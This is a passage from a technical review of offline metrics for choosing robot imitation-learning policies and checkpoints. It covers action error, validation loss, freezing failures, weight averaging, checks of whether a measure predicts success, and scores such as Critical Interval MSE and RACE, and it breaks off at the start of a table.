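When several actions would work, a policy that fails can get a better offline score than one that succeeds. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and operators steer 30 degrees left in half the demonstrations and 30 degrees right in the other half. A policy that always steers 30 degrees left avoids the obstacle, but its error is zero in half the demonstrations and 60 degrees in the rest, so its average squared error is 1,800. A policy that drives straight into the obstacle is 30 degrees off every time, so its average squared error is 900. Both policies have an average absolute error of 30 degrees.

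Sometimes the ambiguity comes from missing information. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a junction where the correct action for the same camera view could be to go straight, left or right, depending on the route. Giving the policy the navigation command resolves this ambiguity. It doesn't help when either way around an obstacle is acceptable, or when one operator pauses longer than another before the same movement.

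Many researchers attribute the success of diffusion policies to their ability to represent several options at once instead of averaging them. Pan and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, at moments when several options seemed plausible, such as when the robot could push a T-shaped block from either side. Repeated samples from a flow-matching policy formed a single cluster instead of separate left and right groups. They then replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which should cause failures if the policy switches between incompatible options. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on the block task, from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% on Tool Hang.

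Averaging over incompatible options therefore seems to be a smaller problem on these benchmarks than the usual explanation implies. Prediction error could still be a misleading score, because a policy that always goes left gets a large error wherever the demonstrator went right.

Matching one demonstrator's movements more closely may bring little practical benefit. In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies of several sizes on simulated kitchen tasks. With 50 demonstrations per task, increasing the model from 44 million to 219 million parameters lowered held-out action error by about 5% and raised success by six percentage points. With 2,900 demonstrations per task, the same increase lowered action error by 23%, but success again rose by about six points. Yang and colleagues suggest that limited variety in the data could be responsible, because the benchmark generates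 its demonstrations by transforming a fixed set of human ones.

### Copying the previous action

Recorded actions change little from one frame to the next, so a policy can predict well by repeating the previous action. In a ten-second demonstration recorded at 30 frames a second, a robot arm might wait, move and then stop. A policy that only had to output "move" or "stay" could copy the previous choice and be wrong on two of the 300 frames, an error rate of 0.7%. On a robot that starts at rest, the same policy would keep outputting "stay" and never complete the task.

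Cowling describes two earlier findings of this kind. Wen and colleagues (2020) found that policies with access to past observations can learn to repeat the expert's previous action instead of working out the next one. Codevilla and colleagues (2019) described an "inertia problem" in driving. In their data a stopped car usually stayed stopped, and the trained policies sometimes failed to set off again. When a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, staying still is the correct action in hundreds of frames before the brief moment when the car should move.

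The policy is already wrong on the recorded frames where the action changes, but those frames barely affect the average, so this failure can occur without a gradual drift into unfamiliar situations. Idle frames can even improve a bad policy's score. Cowling makes this point about an arm that never left its rest position, since holding still counts as correct in the opening frames of a demonstration, before the operator moves.

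The policy can develop this habit without direct access to its previous action, because the current observation may reveal that action. A blurred image suggests that the arm is already moving, and a lit brake indicator on a dashboard shows that the driver is already braking. A policy that relies on the brake indicator can predict recorded braking very well, but it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

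### Neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently

The success rates in the robomimic runs swung widely from one evaluation to the next. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied such swings in a setting designed to exclude the usual explanations. They trained a policy to imitate an expert neural-network controller on Walker2d. Both the expert and the simulation were deterministic. The dataset contained 1,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps, and the imitating network was of a type that could represent the expert exactly.

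Validation loss fell smoothly, but the simulator's reward, which measures the distance and stability of the walking, rose and fell sharply, even between consecutive training updates. The researchers also moved the weights of one good checkpoint by tiny amounts in two directions and ran 20 rollouts at each point. The loss changed almost linearly, while the reward jumped erratically.

The cause was the randomness of ordinary training. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so it moves the weights partly in the right direction and partly at random. The random part hardly affects the prediction of any single action, but the walker's movements feed back into the policy, which magnifies the effect over 1,000 steps. As an illustration, a deviation that grows by 0.1% per step is 2.7 times as large after 1,000 steps, while one that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times as large.

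Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training setup. The swings persisted with larger and smaller networks, with standard ways of reducing overfitting, and with fresh expert data at every update. They shrank when the researchers used much larger batches or rapidly reduced the size of the updates, but either change meant that training needed more computation or went more slowly.

The most practical remedy was weight averaging. Alongside the weights $\theta$ that training is adjusting, the program keeps a running average $\tilde\theta$ and updates it at each step:

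$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

The number $\gamma$ is small, so each new set of weights changes the average only slightly. This is an exponential moving average, or EMA.

The paper uses a "cliff" to explain why averaging helps. Suppose a policy has a single weight. It walks well if that weight is within 0.10 of the ideal value and falls over otherwise. If the loss is half the squared distance from the ideal, moving from 0.09 to 0.11 away raises the loss by only 0.002 but makes the policy fall over. Now suppose training noise makes the weight alternate between 0.11 above the ideal and 0.11 below it. Every saved checkpoint falls over, but the average of their weights is almost exactly ideal. Averaging can't correct an error that is always in the same direction.

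Averaging reduced the swings in every setup Block and colleagues tried, and never hurt performance. The swings were milder on some other simulated bodies. In a separate check, they were harmless for a simulated quadcopter but more noticeable for diffusion policies on PushT. The team also saw a similar effect in small language models trained to write children's stories. Checkpoints a few updates apart could begin the same story and then continue it differently, although this shows sensitivity to the weights and not necessarily a difference in quality.

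Evidence from real robots is more limited. Cowling compared 11 pairs of models trained with and without weight averaging. Action errors within each pair differed by at most 1.5%, and most types of policy performed about the same on the robot with or without averaging. The exception was Diffusion Policy trained on demonstrations that included the idle opening frames. Two such models trained with averaging began moving in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for the two trained without it. Cowling trained the models in each pair separately, so the difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

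### What a better offline score could change

The mismatch between loss and output in diffusion and flow-matching policies is the easiest to fix, because an evaluator can measure action error instead of the loss. This requires more computation but doesn't require a robot.

Better scoring data can also help when several actions would be right. If several people demonstrate the task from the same starting position, the evaluator can compare the policy's action with the closest acceptable one instead of a single recorded one. Without such data, the evaluator has to guess which other actions would have worked.

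An evaluator can also detect copying offline, for example by scoring the policy only on frames where the demonstrator's action changes, or by showing it an arm at rest and checking whether the arm begins to move. But these tests find only habits that someone has anticipated.

Compounding error sets a firmer limit. In the construction by Simchowitz and colleagues, two physical systems produce identical demonstrations, and a smooth policy that imitates them well must fail in at least one system. Any score computed only from the policy and those demonstrations is the same for both systems, so it can't be used to tell which one the policy will fail in. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about learners that can't match the expert exactly, for example because a robot's body differs from a person's. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and it can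 find out which ones are serious only by interacting with the environment. A simulator or a model of the robot's dynamics could supply some of this information, but the results would depend on its accuracy.

A more precise version of the same loss is also unlikely to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints. On Walker2d the loss was already precise, and it barely changed where the reward jumped. Weight averaging can make the choice between neighbouring checkpoints matter less, but finding out whether the averaged policy works still requires rollouts.

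## Checking whether an offline measure predicts robot success

Before relying on an offline measure, a laboratory can check it against rollouts of policies it has already trained. This takes robot time, so it makes most sense for a laboratory that expects to make the same kind of choice many times. The check has six steps:

1. Name the choice that the measure has to support. It could be between checkpoints of one training run, random seeds, amounts of training data or types of policy.
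2. Score a set of policies offline and run the same policies on the robot under fixed conditions.
3. Test whether a shared cause, such as the amount of training data, explains the agreement between score and success.
4. After trying many measures, apply a stricter standard of significance.
5. Leave out each policy in turn and see whether the correlation keeps its sign.
6. Sort the failures by type and work out which types the measure can detect.

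### A measure can work for one choice and fail for another

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, compared held-out action error with simulated success in groups of policies that differed in one respect. A perfect measure would have a rank correlation of −1 here. These are four of their six groups:

| What differed | Policies | Rank correlation | Selection regret (percentage points) |
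|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Size of the part that generates actions | 5 | −0.70 | 2.9 |
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | 25.8 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | 9.2 |

With five policies, a random order gives a correlation of +0.90 or higher about one time in 24, so the reversal for data amounts could be luck. But someone who had checked the measure only on training steps would have had good reason to trust it, and using it to compare amounts of data would have lost them nine points of success. Pooling all 27 policies gives a correlation of −0.61, which hides the difference between the groups.

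The choice also affects how to measure agreement. Pearson's correlation, $r$, measures how closely the points follow a straight line. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that $r$ can be unstable when policies have similar success rates. Rank correlation doesn't assume a straight line, but it ignores how far apart two wrongly ordered policies are.

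*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes a measure that takes the size of the mistake into account, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, one looks at all the others that the proxy ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest gap in success rate. MMRV is the average of these gaps:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|J_i - J_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

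Here $J_i$ is the success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the proxy puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example with checkpoints A to E, validation loss swapped C and D, whose success rates were 50% and 85%. The worst gap is 0.35 for C and D and zero for the rest, so MMRV is 0.14. If the loss had instead swapped C and E, whose success rates are five points apart, MMRV would be 0.02.

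### Collecting matched scores and rollouts

Cowling's study of validation loss shows how much work this kind of check can take. It covers ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5, a pretrained model with about 4.1 billion weights that also takes images and a written instruction. Cowling trained each model on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations of the ball task, usually with several random seeds. Each smaller set was part of the next larger one. In total, Cowling compared offline scores for 82 checkpoints with the results of 930 rollouts.

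The robot trials come from an earlier experiment, which Cowling (2026) describes in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*. Every checkpoint was tested on the same ten arrangements of the balls. The operator, who knew which model was running, wrote down each outcome. Cowling later checked these notes against the camera and joint recordings and found errors in 27 of the 1,340 notes from the full experiment. Correcting them lowered the number of successes from 473 to 463. The overall error rate is small, but when a checkpoint has only ten rollouts, one wrong entry changes its success rate by ten percentage points.

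The held-out demonstrations need similar care. Cowling drew the 25 demonstrations from all nine recording batches because the lighting differed slightly between batches. The scoring program also will not run if a model's training set contains any of these demonstrations.

Ideally, the same people should record the training data and the held-out data. Huang and colleagues tested both matched and mismatched operators on a real robot. On two tasks, the same operators recorded both datasets, and lower error went with better performance in all four comparisons, with rank correlations from −0.20 to −1.00. On two other tasks, different operators recorded the held-out data, and the correlations ranged from −0.80 to +0.60. The operators' styles plausibly explain this difference, but that is not proven, because each comparison involved only four policies and the tasks also differed.

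### Removing the effect of data quantity

Across Cowling's 20 ACT checkpoints, action error has a rank correlation of −0.88 with success, but differences in the amount of training data could produce this correlation. A policy trained on 200 demonstrations usually has a lower error and succeeds more often than one trained on 12. Any number that tracks the amount of training data, including the amount itself, would therefore correlate with success.

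Cowling checked for this in two ways. He first ran a simulation that set each checkpoint's chance of success to the average for all checkpoints of that type with the same number of demonstrations. Offline error can't contain any further information about success in this simulation, so the resulting correlation is what data quantity alone would produce. He then subtracted the average error and average success for each amount of data, which leaves only the differences between checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations.

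| Policy | Checkpoints | Observed correlation | Expected from data quantity alone (95% range) | Correlation with data quantity held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle openings removed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
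| Diffusion Policy, original data | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

For all five, the observed correlation is about what data quantity alone would produce, and none of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant. Lower prediction error may still be part of why more data helps. But a developer already knows how many demonstrations each policy received, and here the offline score added no useful information beyond that number.

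The last column is weaker evidence about choosing between seeds because the ACT seeds' results on the robot differed by no more than expected from chance, so there may have been no real differences to predict. SmolVLA is a better test because its seeds differed by more than chance. With 200 demonstrations, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of the ten rollouts for the four seeds, while their action errors differed by only about 1%.

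Loss on the training data is an even worse way to compare models trained on different amounts of data. Cowling measured it on 12 demonstrations that every model had trained on. For ACT, higher loss went with more success (correlation +0.86). A model trained on only those 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly and still do badly on the robot.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation. Across 50 policies, covering five data amounts, five model sizes and two seeds, the rank correlation between action error and success was −0.98. But they warn that the error doesn't reliably rank nearby checkpoints. In a separate comparison, lengthening the policy's memory from five observations to ten lowered the error from 0.138 to 0.132, but success also fell, from 50.7% to 48.3%. The drop is small, though it occurred with both seeds.

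Data quantity doesn't explain all of the agreement in that study. In ten comparisons between a 44-million-parameter and a 219-million-parameter model trained on the same data, the larger model always had lower error and higher success. Action error can therefore reflect real differences between models, at least when those differences are large.

### When the ranking of policy types is reversed

When Cowling compared different types of policy with 200 demonstrations, those with higher action error generally succeeded more often, the opposite of what a proxy should show. The rank correlation between error and success was +0.90 across the five rows of the table above. Diffusion Policy trained on the original data had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of data. ACT had the highest error and succeeded in 35 of 40 rollouts with 200 demonstrations.

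Part of the reversal comes from how the study measures error. Cowling scores all the actions a policy executes before planning again, which is 100 steps for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. Actions further in the future are harder to predict, so ACT is at a disadvantage regardless of its quality. Scoring every policy over the same 24 steps would be fairer, which Cowling suggests but has not yet done.

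SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only two types scored over the same number of steps. Their errors with 200 demonstrations were almost equal, but π0.5 succeeded nearly twice as often. To explain that difference, Cowling had to look at how the rollouts failed.

### The arm that never starts

The most common failure in Cowling's trials was that the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 106 of 110 rollouts of Diffusion Policy trained on the original data and in 94 of 200 rollouts of SmolVLA, but never with ACT or π0.5. The motors were working, but the policy's commands kept the arm close to where it began. These failures were easy to identify because no joint moved more than 47 degrees in any of them, while at least one joint moved 108 degrees or more in every other rollout.

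Held-out demonstrations can't include a robot that never starts moving, because the operator always moved eventually. The closest case is the wait before the first movement, which lasted a median of 2.8 seconds, and a policy that stays still scores well on those frames.

The length of the wait may explain why only some policies froze. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predicted about 1.6 seconds ahead, so in the first frames of most demonstrations the correct prediction contained no movement. ACT predicted 3.3 seconds ahead, which usually included the start of the movement. But π0.5 predicted no further ahead than SmolVLA and always started moving, so this can't be the whole explanation.

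Cowling then removed the idle opening from every demonstration and retrained Diffusion Policy. In four matched combinations of seed and data amount, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts (5%) to 34 of 70 (49%). The two groups of models were tested on different days, so Cowling also retrained a model on the original data and tested it alongside the new ones. That model failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts, so a change in the robot or the room is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

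Neither validation loss nor action error reflected this improvement. When Cowling scored the new models on held-out demonstrations with the idle openings removed, their scores looked slightly worse than before. The two sets of held-out data contain different frames, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but anyone choosing by them would have had no reason to prefer the new models.

Lighting also affected whether the arm started. The trials took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. When Cowling tested five of the original Diffusion Policy checkpoints in both conditions, the arm started in 16 of 50 rollouts in bright light and 2 of 50 in dim light. Held-out data recorded in the same light as the training data can't show this sensitivity either.

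Removing the opening wait is a narrower change than deleting every pause. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, observed that people often pause before a difficult movement, such as a grasp or an insertion, and that policies trained on these pauses can get stuck at the same point. They found that filtering out pauses and small movements takes careful tuning and can make a policy less precise. They instead detect when the robot has stalled and nudge it back towards its starting position. On a real connector-insertion task, this raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points.

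#### Separating starting from succeeding

Once Cowling excluded the rollouts that never started, most of the difference between SmolVLA and π0.5 disappeared. These are the results with 200 demonstrations:

| Policy | Action error | Rollouts that started | Success in all rollouts | Success in rollouts that started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.98 | 21 of 40 | 38% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 5.11 | 40 of 40 | 73% | 73% |

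The two policies have similar action errors and similar success once they are moving. The evidence is limited because SmolVLA's 71% success rate comes from 21 rollouts, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 86%.

Across all 20 SmolVLA checkpoints, action error had a rank correlation of only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but −0.81 with success in rollouts where it did start. Cowling concludes that offline error is informative once the arm is moving. But the −0.81 figure needs the same check as the earlier correlations, because it combines models trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Success among started rollouts rose from 11% to 71% over that range, so data quantity could account for much of the correlation.

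Separating the failures is still useful because it shows what to fix. A policy that freezes may need different training data, while one that reaches for the ball and misses may need more demonstrations or a better view. Cowling proposes an offline test for freezing that would show a policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. The test's value will depend on whether its results match how often each policy starts moving on the real robot.

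### Choosing a checkpoint within one run

Cowling's 700 intermediate checkpoints show how the offline scores change during training. The table compares the effect of using more data with the effect of training ten times longer, from the first saved checkpoint to the last:

| Policy | Change in action error, 12 to 200 demonstrations | Change in action error from training longer on 12 / 200 demonstrations | Final validation loss relative to first checkpoint, 12 / 200 demonstrations |
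|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −40% | −4% / −2% | 1.0 / 1.0 times |
| Diffusion Policy, original data | −39% | −2% / −29% | 3.5 / 4.7 times |
| Diffusion Policy, idle openings removed | −40% | +3% / −18% | 2.8 / 5.3 times |
| SmolVLA | −31% | +2% / −12% | 2.8 / 2.0 times |

For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, action error stayed about level or fell while the loss rose. Stopping these runs at their lowest loss would have kept checkpoints with action error up to 41% higher than at the end of training.

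Cowling therefore recommends using action error to decide when to stop training. By this measure, only Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations was still improving when training ended. The final checkpoints Cowling tested on the robot were also close to the best in their runs by this measure. Their average action error was at most 5.3% above the lowest in the run for every policy and amount of data.

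This recommendation assumes that robot success tracks action error during a training run, which the study couldn't test because it ran only final checkpoints on the robot. The results come from one task and one arm, with only about ten rollouts for most checkpoints, so small differences between checkpoints could easily be noise.

Kim and colleagues did test selection within a training run, and their results are less favourable to action error. In simulation, they trained flow-matching policies on eight two-armed tasks and tested each checkpoint 200 times. Validation loss on held-out demonstrations had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with success, with the sign reversed so that +1 is ideal. On the same scale, squared action error had a correlation of −0.22. Choosing by loss found the best of the 12 checkpoints in 31% of training runs, and choosing by action error never did. A random choice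 would find it in about 8%.

On a real robot, loss and action error both tended to rank Diffusion Policy checkpoints in the reverse order of their success, but agreed moderately well with success for π0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that π0.5's extensive pretraining makes its loss a better guide to real improvement. These results make it risky to rely on either measure as a general rule for choosing checkpoints within a run. A laboratory would need to test the measure on checkpoints from its own type of policy.

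### Searching through many measures

Testing more measures makes it more likely that a laboratory will find one that works, but also that a useless one will appear to work. If a laboratory tests 67 useless measures and accepts any correlation with a p-value below 0.05, it should expect about three false discoveries. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 97%.

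In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared 67 offline measures with robot success. The measures included validation loss, several kinds of action error, the smoothness of the predicted movement and signs of uncertainty within the neural network. The robot, an arm with a five-fingered hand, had to unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another. Across the whole study, they tested 281 policies from seven families in about 1,700 trials.

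To count as reliable, a correlation had to meet three conditions. It had to come from at least ten checkpoints, keep its sign when the researchers left out any single policy, and pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. This correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Here $m$ is the number of tests, $k$ is the position in the sorted list, and $q$ is the tolerated share of false discoveries, which Abbas and colleagues set at 5%. The last result in the list that meets the condition passes, as do all those with smaller p-values. In a set of 67 tests, the fifth-smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0037 to meet the condition.

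Leaving out one policy at a time helps show whether a single policy is driving the correlation. Suppose four policies have action errors of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 and success rates of 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%, and a fifth has an error of 8.0 and never succeeds. Across all five, $r$ is −0.96, which looks excellent. Without the fifth, $r$ is +1.00. The measure detects the broken policy but ranks the working ones backwards.

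Abbas and colleagues found only one group in which any measure passed, 21 insertion checkpoints of iDP3. This diffusion policy represents the scene as a cloud of 3D points. Five measures of the hand's predicted path (speed, length, directness, jerkiness and vibration) correlated negatively with successful insertion, with $r$ between −0.70 and −0.80. They correlated so strongly with one another (0.82 to 0.99) that they amount to a single measure of smoothness. For the same checkpoints, validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 with successful insertion.

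The researchers suggest that predictions that jump from frame to frame make the hand hover and miss the socket. This is plausible, but their three conditions don't rule out a shared cause of the jumps and the misses. For example, some iDP3 insertion policies had trained on extra demonstrations of correcting a misaligned connector, which could have affected both smoothness and success.

No offline measure predicted how often the robot grasped the connector and pulled it out. Abbas and colleagues think that grasps fail at the first moment of contact, which replaying recorded observations doesn't reproduce. They could still study insertion because they scored it only in trials where the robot had already removed the connector. If they had scored only the whole task, failed grasps could have hidden the relationship between smoothness and successful insertion.

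The smoothness score would also be misleading for a policy that freezes. An arm that barely moves has a short path, a low speed and very little jerk, so Cowling's worst policy could get an excellent score. It is safer to use smoothness only for insertion policies of the same type, after checking that they move.

A measure discovered in a search also needs to be tested on policies that were not used in that search. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports such a test on diffusion policies for the Can task. Its measure is how strongly a policy's predicted actions respond to an error in its position readings. Across 16 policies, those with weaker responses tended to succeed less often when the readings were perfect (rank correlation 0.93), even though a weak response looks like robustness. The researchers fitted a curve to the rollouts of some policies and used it to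 predict the success rates of others. The measure met the accuracy requirement they had set beforehand, which was to predict success within 15 percentage points, but so far only for diffusion policies on that one task.

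## Offline scores built to rank checkpoints

Validation loss and action error both average over every recorded step, so they can hide errors at the few moments that decide whether a task succeeds. Suppose a robot has to pick up a bottle, and the grasp takes 15 of the demonstration's 300 steps. Policy A is off by 10 millimetres during the grasp and by 1 millimetre the rest of the time, so it misses the bottle. Policy B is off by 1 millimetre during the grasp and by 3 millimetres otherwise, so it succeeds. The average error is 1.45 millimetres for A and 2.9 for B, so choosing the lower average would select A, the policy that fails.

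Kim and colleagues tested this dilution on a simulated task in which a robot puts a lid on a box. They added noise to one trained policy, either a small amount at every step or four times as much only at decisive moments, such as lining up the lid. Both versions raised the average squared action error by about 2.5%. Over the same 50 starting scenes, noise at every step lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points, while noise at decisive moments lowered it by 40.

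Three newer scores are meant to count the errors that matter. All of them compare a policy's predictions with expert actions, but they vary in how they treat harmless differences.

### Off-manifold norm

Pan and colleagues introduced the off-manifold norm in December 2025. It measures the part of a predicted action that can't be built from the expert's actions in similar situations. To compute it for one situation:

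1. Find the $k$ training situations closest to it.
2. Put the expert's actions from those situations into a matrix $A$, one action per column. If the policy predicts several steps at once, each column lists the values for all of those steps.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that comes closest to the predicted action $a$, and measure the distance that remains:

$$\text{OMN}(a) = \min_{c}\,\lVert a - Ac \rVert_2$$

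Here $c$ is the list of weights. Suppose that in two similar situations the expert moved (4, 1, 0) and (5, −1, 0) millimetres forward, sideways and up. Weighted sums of these movements can produce any horizontal movement but no vertical one. A prediction of (2, 2, 0) therefore gets a perfect score of 0, although it differs from both expert actions. A prediction of (4.5, 0, 1) scores 1 because it includes one millimetre of upward movement.

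The formula is very permissive within the expert's directions. The weights can be negative or zero, so moving straight backwards also scores zero, as does staying still if the data record actions as movements. The value of $k$ must be smaller than the number of values in an action, since otherwise the weighted sums can usually reproduce any prediction.

Pan and colleagues computed the score on simulated states rather than ordinary held-out frames. They added noise to the expert's actions, ran the noisy actions in a simulator, and computed the policy's action from the slightly wrong position that resulted. This imitates the start of a compounding error. Kim and colleagues later removed the need for a simulator by applying the same formula to recorded observations.

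### Critical Interval MSE

Huang and colleagues published Critical Interval MSE (mean squared error) in June 2026. The score limits the usual action error to the decisive parts of each demonstration. Computing it takes four steps.

An AI agent that can interpret images watches each held-out video and marks the decisive segments, which are the shortest intervals that determine success. The instructions are the same for every task, and a person could follow them too. A segment can start about 5 centimetres before a deliberate contact, or about 10 centimetres from a target that needs careful alignment. It can also cover a visibly risky movement, such as squeezing past an obstacle. The agent leaves out free movement and idle time, and marks only the last attempt if the demonstrator tried something several times.

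**Apply the smoothing that the robot uses.** Many policies predict a chunk of future actions at every step, so several predictions exist for the same moment. Temporal ensembling averages them:

$$\bar f(o_t)_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} f(o_{t-h})_{i+h}$$

Here $f(o_t)_i$ is the action for step $i$ of the chunk predicted from observation $o_t$, and $H$ is the number of chunks averaged, which was eight in these experiments. Scoring the raw predictions would test actions the robot never carries out.

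**A score can allow small differences in timing.** Suppose the expert's gripper commands over four steps are 0, 0, 1, 1 and the policy's are 0, 1, 1, 1. The policy closes the gripper one step early, so comparing the sequences step by step gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Dynamic time warping instead matches each prediction to a nearby expert step, keeping both sequences in order, and finds the match with the lowest average error. If matched steps can be one step apart, the error here is zero.

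The final score is the median error over all the marked frames. This keeps a few extreme frames from dominating, but it can also hide a brief mistake. If 7 of 15 grasp frames are badly wrong, the median error can still be low.

### RACE

RACE, which Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, gives each situation its own tolerance and lowers the weight of everything after a serious error. It needs held-out successful runs as references.

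To set the tolerance $\eta$ at a recorded observation, the evaluator finds the $k$ most similar observations in the reference runs, using a fixed image-recognition network and the robot's joint positions to judge similarity. It then measures the distance between each pair of action chunks taken at those observations and sets $\eta$ to a chosen percentile of the distances. The tolerance is therefore tight where successful runs contain nearly the same action, as in a precise placement, and loose where their actions differ, as in free movement.

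The evaluator next measures how far the checkpoint's prediction lies from the reference action. The distance $\delta$ is the average over the worse half of the steps in the chunk, so a short but large error still counts. Any distance within the tolerance scores 1, and larger ones score less:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\max\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\eta} - 1,\; 0\right)\right)$$

A prediction at twice the tolerance scores 0.37, and one at three times the tolerance scores 0.14. Millimetres and degrees aren't comparable, so RACE scores position, rotation and individual joints as separate groups. It combines the $G$ group scores into one step score $p$, which leans towards the lower ones:

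$$p = -\log\!\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} e^{-w_g}\right)$$

The pull towards the lowest score is fairly weak. If six joints score 1 and a seventh scores 0, the step still scores 0.78.

Finally, RACE multiplies the step scores together as the demonstration proceeds, averages this running product over time, and then averages over all the reference runs:

$$C_t = C_{t-1}\,p_t,\quad C_0 = 1, \qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t$$

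In the following example, step 3 is a grasp with a tolerance of 1 millimetre, and the other steps have a tolerance of 4 millimetres. The errors are rounded.

| Step | Tolerance | A: error | A: step score | A: running product | B: error | B: step score | B: running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.4 mm | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 4 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.4 mm | 0.9 | 0.81 |
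| 3 | 1 mm | 2.6 mm | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.1 mm | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 | 0.20 | 4.4 mm | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| **Average** | | **1.4 mm** | **0.80** | **0.60** | **3.6 mm** | **0.90** | **0.77** |

Policy A has the lower average error, but B has the higher RACE score. The tolerances alone would have ranked B first here, because B also has the higher average step score. The running product matters when errors come at different times. A's final score would be 0.20 if its bad step came first and 0.80 if it came last.

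Because RACE gives credit for early progress, it doesn't always match the success rate. A policy that does everything right until it drops the object at the last moment can get a high score and still fail every rollout. Long demonstrations also need generous tolerances, because a score of 0.9 at each of 300 steps gives a final score of only 0.03, which depends almost entirely on the opening steps.

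### Comparing different models

The three scores have been tested in quite different ways, and no study compares all of them on the same policies. Pan and colleagues used the off-manifold norm to explain why some training methods work better than others. On Tool Hang, one network architecture succeeded 20% of the time when trained to predict actions directly and 76% when trained with flow matching, even though the flow-matching version had the higher held-out action error (0.080 against 0.063). Among the training methods they compared, those that performed best also had the lowest off-manifold norm.

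That evidence comes from 32 states in one simulated task, and the policies differed in training method, not in how long they had trained. Pan and colleagues suspect that errors outside the expert's usual directions do more damage, but they call for more work to establish this and don't know why flow matching reduces such errors. *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* (2026) provides some indirect support. Its policy, which pulls actions towards a chosen set of valid ones, succeeded more often on Square and on a disturbed version of PushT, although its success rates were still below the best published ones.

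Huang and colleagues tested Critical Interval MSE on 27 simulated policies, running each one 240 times. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for raw action error (−1 is ideal for both). The policy with the lowest raw error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which had the lowest Critical Interval MSE.

Critical Interval MSE picked the best policy, but that result depends on one outstanding policy, π0.5, which succeeded 53% of the time when no other policy exceeded 29%. Without π0.5, the score would still have done clearly better than raw error, picking a policy 1.2 points below the best rather than 17.9.

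The results for each group of policies show where the improvement comes from:

| What differed | Policies | Rank correlation, raw error | Rank correlation, Critical Interval MSE | Regret, raw error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 25.8 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 |
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 | 1.3 |
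| Size of the part that generates actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.9 |
| Vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.8 |

Critical Interval MSE had zero regret in every group, though sometimes by a very small margin. Among the models whose action-generating parts differed in size, the best policy scored 2.891 and the runner-up 2.893. Picking the runner-up would have lowered success by about six points.

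The new score also corrected the reversed ranking of policies trained on different amounts of data, but the improvement is smaller than the change in sign suggests. The four policies trained on at least 40% of the data had nearly identical scores (2.894 to 2.914) and similar success rates (17.5% to 20.0%). The main change was that the policy trained on the least data, which succeeded 10.8% of the time, now ranked last instead of first.

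These results show no benefit for choosing a checkpoint within one training run, because raw error already ranked the five checkpoints perfectly. The run was also an easy test because success was still rising when it ended. Success rose at every checkpoint, from 7.5% to 27.5%, so keeping the last one would have worked too.

Huang and colleagues also removed and added parts of their score to see which ones mattered:

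| Version | Rank correlation | Regret (points) |
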